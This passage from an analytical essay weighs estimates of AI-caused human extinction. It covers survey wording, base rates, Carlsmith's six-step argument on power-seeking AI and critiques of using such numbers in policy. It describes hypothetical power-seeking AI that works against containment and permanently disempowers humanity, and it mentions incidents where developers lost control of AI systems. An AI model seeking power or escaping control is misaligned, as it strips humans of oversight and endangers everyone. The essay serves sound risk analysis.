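Hubinger's estimate is one person's, while the other three figures are medians, and no conversion can remove that difference. Among the tournament's superforecasters and experts, estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, after someone analysing the data removed seven answers of exactly zero. About one participant in twenty therefore gave 37% or higher, far above Hubinger's lower bound. The 95th percentile is nearly 400,000 times the 5th, a much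 larger gap than the 26-fold one in the table. A lab insider who disagrees with a group's median may therefore still agree with many of its members.

### A question that would make future figures comparable

Most of these assumptions would be unnecessary if organisers asked a few more questions. The following form would fit on one card and uses the definition of AGI from the Summit's survey, with small changes.

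> *Allow for whatever you expect governments, companies and everyone else to do. Answer in per cent, with as many decimals as you like, or as "1 in X". If you have no idea, tick the box marked "no idea" instead of writing a number.*
>
> 1. *What is the probability that AI will have caused the death of every human before 1 January 2037? Before 1 January 2050? Before 1 January 2100?*
> 2. *What is the probability that, on 1 January 2100, humans are alive but have permanently lost control of their future to AI?*
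> 3. *What is the probability that, before 1 January 2100, AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025 better and more cheaply than people?*
> 4. *If that happens, what is the probability that AI will have caused the death of every human before 1 January 2100?*

The three dates show how the forecaster thinks the risk changes over time, so nobody has to assume it is constant. The second question replaces the five-to-one ratio with the forecaster's own split. Its answer can be added to the 2100 figure because the two outcomes exclude each other. Every question specifies AI as the cause, unlike the Summit's.

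The last two questions also let the organiser check whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who answers 80% to the third and 5% to the fourth has implied at least a 4% chance of extinction by 2100, because 0.8 × 5% is 4%. If the same person wrote 1% for that date, the organiser can point out the conflict and let them decide which number to change. A large survey should also randomly assign half of its respondents to answer in percentages and half to answer as "1 in X", without examples, to measure how much the format affects experts' answers.

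Some people will give up before the end of a longer form, and readers will still interpret "permanently lost control" differently. It also requires six numbers from people who may have thought seriously about only one. A journalist with time for only one question should ask for the probability that AI kills everyone before 1 January 2100, and print the date and the outcome next to the answer.

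## What base rates and step-by-step arguments can add

An insurer can check a driver's estimate of his own crash risk against the records of thousands of similar drivers. Checking an extinction estimate this way requires choosing a reference class, and the possible choices lead to base rates that differ more than a thousandfold.

### Humanity's survival record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards posed a high yearly risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assuming a constant yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have about one chance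 in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, the likely upper limit for all natural hazards combined, adds up to about 0.09% between 2022 and 2100. Even the tournament's fairly sceptical superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction in that period, about four times as high.

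The bound doesn't cover dangers that people create. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious bound on the annual risk from natural hazards. Researchers can't estimate that risk, or the risk from AI, from the 200,000 years that humans survived without nuclear weapons.

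### The evidence survivors never see

Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so everyone who studies the past finds an unbroken record of survival, whether their ancestors were safe or merely lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long survival therefore can't show by itself that planet-destroying disasters are rare. They used the Earth's age to estimate how often such disasters happen. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed relatively late, which implies at most one such disaster per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. This bound doesn't cover disasters caused by humans.

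Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same bias undermines their result. Suppose human species typically die out after 1,000 years and usually need a million years to develop science. A few would still develop it, but nearly all of those would do so unusually fast and would therefore have a short past. A 200,000-year past would still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

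The bias is severe only if science had almost no chance of developing early. The three researchers find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

The bias is harder to deal with for dangerous technologies. Some physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the RHIC particle collider opened on Long Island in 2000, others asked whether it could destroy the Earth. Neither disaster happened. Someone could list ten such technologies and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (past occurrences + 1) ÷ (past trials + 2). Zero disasters in ten trials gives 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%, for the next technology. Zero in a hundred gives about 1%, so the answer depends heavily on what goes on the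 list. And people alive today would count zero disasters even if every technology on the list had carried a 50% risk.

Some philosophers think survivors should feel reassured anyway. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same logic, humanity would have only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten technologies that each carried a 50% risk of extinction, so our survival is strong evidence against risks that large. It is weak evidence against smaller risks, because humanity would survive ten 1% risks about 90% of the time.

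The collider also shows how strict a standard people can apply to a technology that might kill everyone. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplies the risk by the number of people who would die. One published bound for RHIC put the risk at no more than about 1 in 50 million over ten years, which is an average of 120 deaths in a population of six billion. The paper called this "far from adequately reassuring". By the same calculation, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI comes to about 31 million deaths. But physicists could calculate a bound for the collider because particles from space had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and there is no comparable natural evidence for AI.

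### Meeting a more capable species

Fossils suggest that up to 1.8 mammal species per million died out each year before humans dominated the planet, although some other methods give far lower rates. At the highest rate, a typical species had about a 0.02% chance of extinction per century.

The risk is much higher for animals living alongside humans. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species that have disappeared since 1900. If the species now closest to extinction also vanish by 2050, the total will reach 1,058 of the 29,400 species in the study, or about 2.4% per century. At the background rate, the total would be nine.

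Every other human species is extinct, and our ancestors probably helped eliminate some of them. But most vertebrate species have survived us so far, and humans have advantages that most extinct species lacked. We are numerous, eat almost anything and live nearly everywhere. *Extinction of the human species* points out that people can also learn about a threat and respond to it.

These advantages may be less useful against an intelligent opponent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against efforts to contain it. He nevertheless calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans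 evolved, while people can shape many features of the AI systems they build.

Encounters between human societies suggest that losing power is much more common than dying out. Historians often estimate that the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the 150 years after 1492, largely because of unfamiliar diseases. Some peoples disappeared, but many survived under foreign rule. Japan and Ethiopia faced better-armed empires in the nineteenth century and stayed independent. However, conquerors usually wanted labour, taxes or trade from the people they defeated, while an AI that could do all the work itself would not need to keep anyone alive for those purposes.

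*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) gives one of the highest estimates, a 13% chance that humanity will not survive this century, without using past disasters. It treats a person alive today as a random pick from all the humans who will ever be born. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the eventual total were 100 trillion, only one random pick in a thousand would fall among the first 100 billion, so the argument favours a smaller total and an earlier end. Many philosophers reject the idea that anyone is a random pick from people who don't exist yet. The calculation also uses nothing known about AI.

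| Reference class | Evidence | Implied risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species before human dominance | 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species a year | 0.0002% to 0.02% a century |
| Our own species, natural causes only | 200,000 years of survival | Probably below 0.1% a century |
| Vertebrate species alongside humans | 1,058 of 29,400 lost in 150 years, partly projected | About 2.4% a century |
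| Ten technologies people feared would be fatal | No extinctions | About 8% for the next one, by Laplace's rule |
| All humans who will ever be born | About 100 billion births so far | 13% by 2100 |

Averaging these figures still requires judgment. Suppose someone gives 90% of the weight to the highest background rate for mammals and 10% to the rate for animals living alongside humans. The average is about 0.26% per century, nearly all of it from the second figure, whereas equal weights would give 1.2%. The weight on the second figure is in effect an opinion about whether AI will treat humans roughly as humans have treated other animals, and supporting that opinion requires an argument about AI.

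### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split that argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to have some of them review his report and estimate probabilities for the same steps. The right-hand column gives their combined answers as of May 2023.

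| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Making it safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making an unsafe version that looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
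| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. It covers only existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power, so a dictator who uses obedient AI to take over the world would not count.

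Carlsmith gave the third step only 40%, partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems before release. On the fourth, he thought smaller accidents would give people time to respond, but he was pessimistic that every developer would be careful. The fifth step requires a huge escalation from a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the damage Hurricane Katrina caused.

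By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. His updated report doesn't include new figures for the steps, but fairly small increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would give 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

The superforecasters' answers for each step show a disagreement with Carlsmith that can't be seen in the totals. They gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than he did (42% versus 21%), but the last three a much lower one (0.5% versus 25%). They thought people were quite likely to build dangerous systems but very likely to stop them. They also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values that forecasting skill can't settle.

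When Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six steps would come true, the combined answer was 1%, five times the product of the answers for each step. The two figures can differ because a group's combined answers need not be consistent with one another.

In another part of the project, superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, again higher than the six-step product, though over a much longer period. Carlsmith later wrote that the reviews had changed his views only a little, because he was not persuaded by the reviews' arguments and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions.

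### Linked steps and long chains

A common mistake in such calculations is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers each step alone will give it a 50% chance and multiply the three to get 12.5%. The correct answer is 26% (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³), because the steps tend to happen or fail to happen together.

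A forecaster can get the right answer by raising the probability of each later step, assuming the earlier ones are true. In this example, the second step should be 68% and the third about 76%. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities like these, but he acknowledged that people may struggle to judge how much the truth of one step should change their view of the next. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, likewise warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked.

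The same problem affects models in which several layers of protection guard humanity against disaster. Someone with no idea whether any of four layers will hold might give each a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the probability of disaster in such a state of ignorance is higher than it first appears, because the layers are related.

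The second fault is that extra steps tend to lower the final estimate, because people are often reluctant to write 98% or 99% even for steps that deserve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Breaking survival into steps can instead raise the estimate of disaster. If survival requires ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 89%. Nate Soares and others have criticised Carlsmith's report for presenting catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, when safety may need just as many.

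Carlsmith tried to check for this effect in an appendix. He reduced the argument to three steps, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworked both versions to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to his original numbers.

His six steps also leave out some ways the same outcome could happen. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two, so the product is a lower bound if the individual figures are right.

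These faults don't make a single overall guess more reliable. As Carlsmith replied to a critic under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. Separate steps are also easier to compare with evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched his premises to narrower claims, such as whether some AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. Researchers can test such a claim long before anyone knows whether the final step will come true.

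*My p(doom) is 17.42%* is a more recent example of revising an estimate one step at a time. After this year's incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, its author became more hopeful that warning signs would appear gradually, but still gave developers only a 30% chance of fixing the problem, and the author's overall view barely changed. The two decimal places in the title come from multiplying the probabilities, and nobody can tell a 17.42% risk from an 18% one.

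### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, but they think animal extinctions and industrial accidents can't be used to estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to derive the number from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which they regard as guesswork.

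They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because scores are almost useless for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never writes a number below 1%. Showing from their scores that the unrestricted forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-error rule. A forecaster could therefore report every one-in-a-million danger as 1% for a whole career without anyone noticing.

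Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments could use such forecasts to restrict what people do, such as by banning the open release of AI models, though they don't object to the forecasts as academic work. They argue that officials in a liberal democracy must be able to justify such limits to the people affected, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't a justification. Even officials who use the numbers may not know how to interpret them. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

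Hubinger's "above 10%" provoked similar complaints in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that the public hears such a number as an expert estimate. Epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks to forecast COVID, but nobody has data on AI extinction. He wants researchers to keep warning people but leave out the percentages. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. Harford notes that even Hinton said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

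These critics are right that the figures aren't measurements, and averaging can't remove errors that the forecasters share.

### What the replies get right

A missing base rate doesn't make a risk small. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises the objection that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but concedes that this is only mild comfort. Davila Montenegro sees no scientific basis for announcing that humanity will die by a particular year, but thinks researchers can still study how a disaster might happen. Davila Montenegro also thinks a credible mechanism can justify precautions before anyone has a precise probability.

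Uncertainty also makes confident reassurance harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a sensible rule for a government, but it only determines who has to make the case, and a risk can be high even if nobody has proved that it is.

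Replacing the numbers with words would hide disagreements. Twenty-three NATO officers attached widely different percentages to the same phrases, such as "probable" and "highly unlikely". Carlsmith gave probabilities because he thought "significant risk" would be less clear and harder to disagree with productively. He was right at least about disagreement, because the superforecasters could point to the exact steps they rejected.

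Numerical forecasts can be useful for some events that happen only once. In mid-December 2021, users of Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade more of Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that Russia wouldn't attack. But those forecasters could draw on many past wars and watch troops gathering at the border. The example is a good reply to people who reject all probabilities for unique events, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject them all.

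The strongest reply is that a government has to act on some view of the risk. If it does nothing, it is treating the risk as too small to justify the cost of prevention. How precisely it needs to know the risk depends on the policy it is considering. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.01%. Superforecasters, AI specialists and Hubinger could all support it while still disagreeing about the size of the risk.

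Now suppose a long ban on advanced AI would cost $50 trillion and halve the risk. The threshold would be 1.25%, so the ban would fail the test at the superforecasters' 0.38% and pass it at the specialists' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters much more here, because the decision to adopt a very costly policy depends on a difference that nobody can verify. The assumption that a ban would halve the risk is also a guess. Another of their readers pointed out that policymakers need to estimate what an intervention would change, which is especially hard for AI because companies already try to keep their products under control for commercial reasons.

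Growiec and Prettner use an economic model to reach a similar conclusion about cheap precautions. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and that if the risk can't be eliminated, a planner acting for all of humanity might prefer not to develop the technology. The second result reverses if people's wellbeing can grow without limit, because an immensely rich future could then outweigh the danger.

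*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for precaution if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. A critic commenting on *The basic argument for AI safety* replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the initial estimate for any one decade should be very small. That would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the present, but the median forecast among experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel now puts AGI around 2050, which makes 1% for the next decade look like a conservative estimate.

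Critics and defenders can agree on forecasting events that people will survive and be able to check. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project on smaller disasters that Tetlock has joined, also forecasts larger ones. Harford reports that its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will kill about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Getting from forecasts of smaller losses to an estimate for extinction will still require an argument.

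### Gowers's layers of argument

The mathematician Timothy Gowers decided this autumn to work through the arguments for himself. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that Jacob Tsimerman had announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tsimerman then invited Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be. He had avoided the subject partly for fear of what he might conclude. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

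He did find one use for a number. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation holds whether the risk is 2% or 30%, but it assumes that mathematicians could lower it that much.

Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people immediately, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. In early 2025 his main objection, like Andreessen's, was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places the arguments he used then in the first layer. The reply that a system could be dangerous without wanting anyone dead belongs in the second.

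This approach suggests asking anyone who gives an estimate how many layers they have worked through. Someone who stops after the second layer will probably be more worried than someone who stops after the first, and a good argument in the third could reverse that. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes that people who dismiss the risk will at least learn the standard replies and find answers to them.
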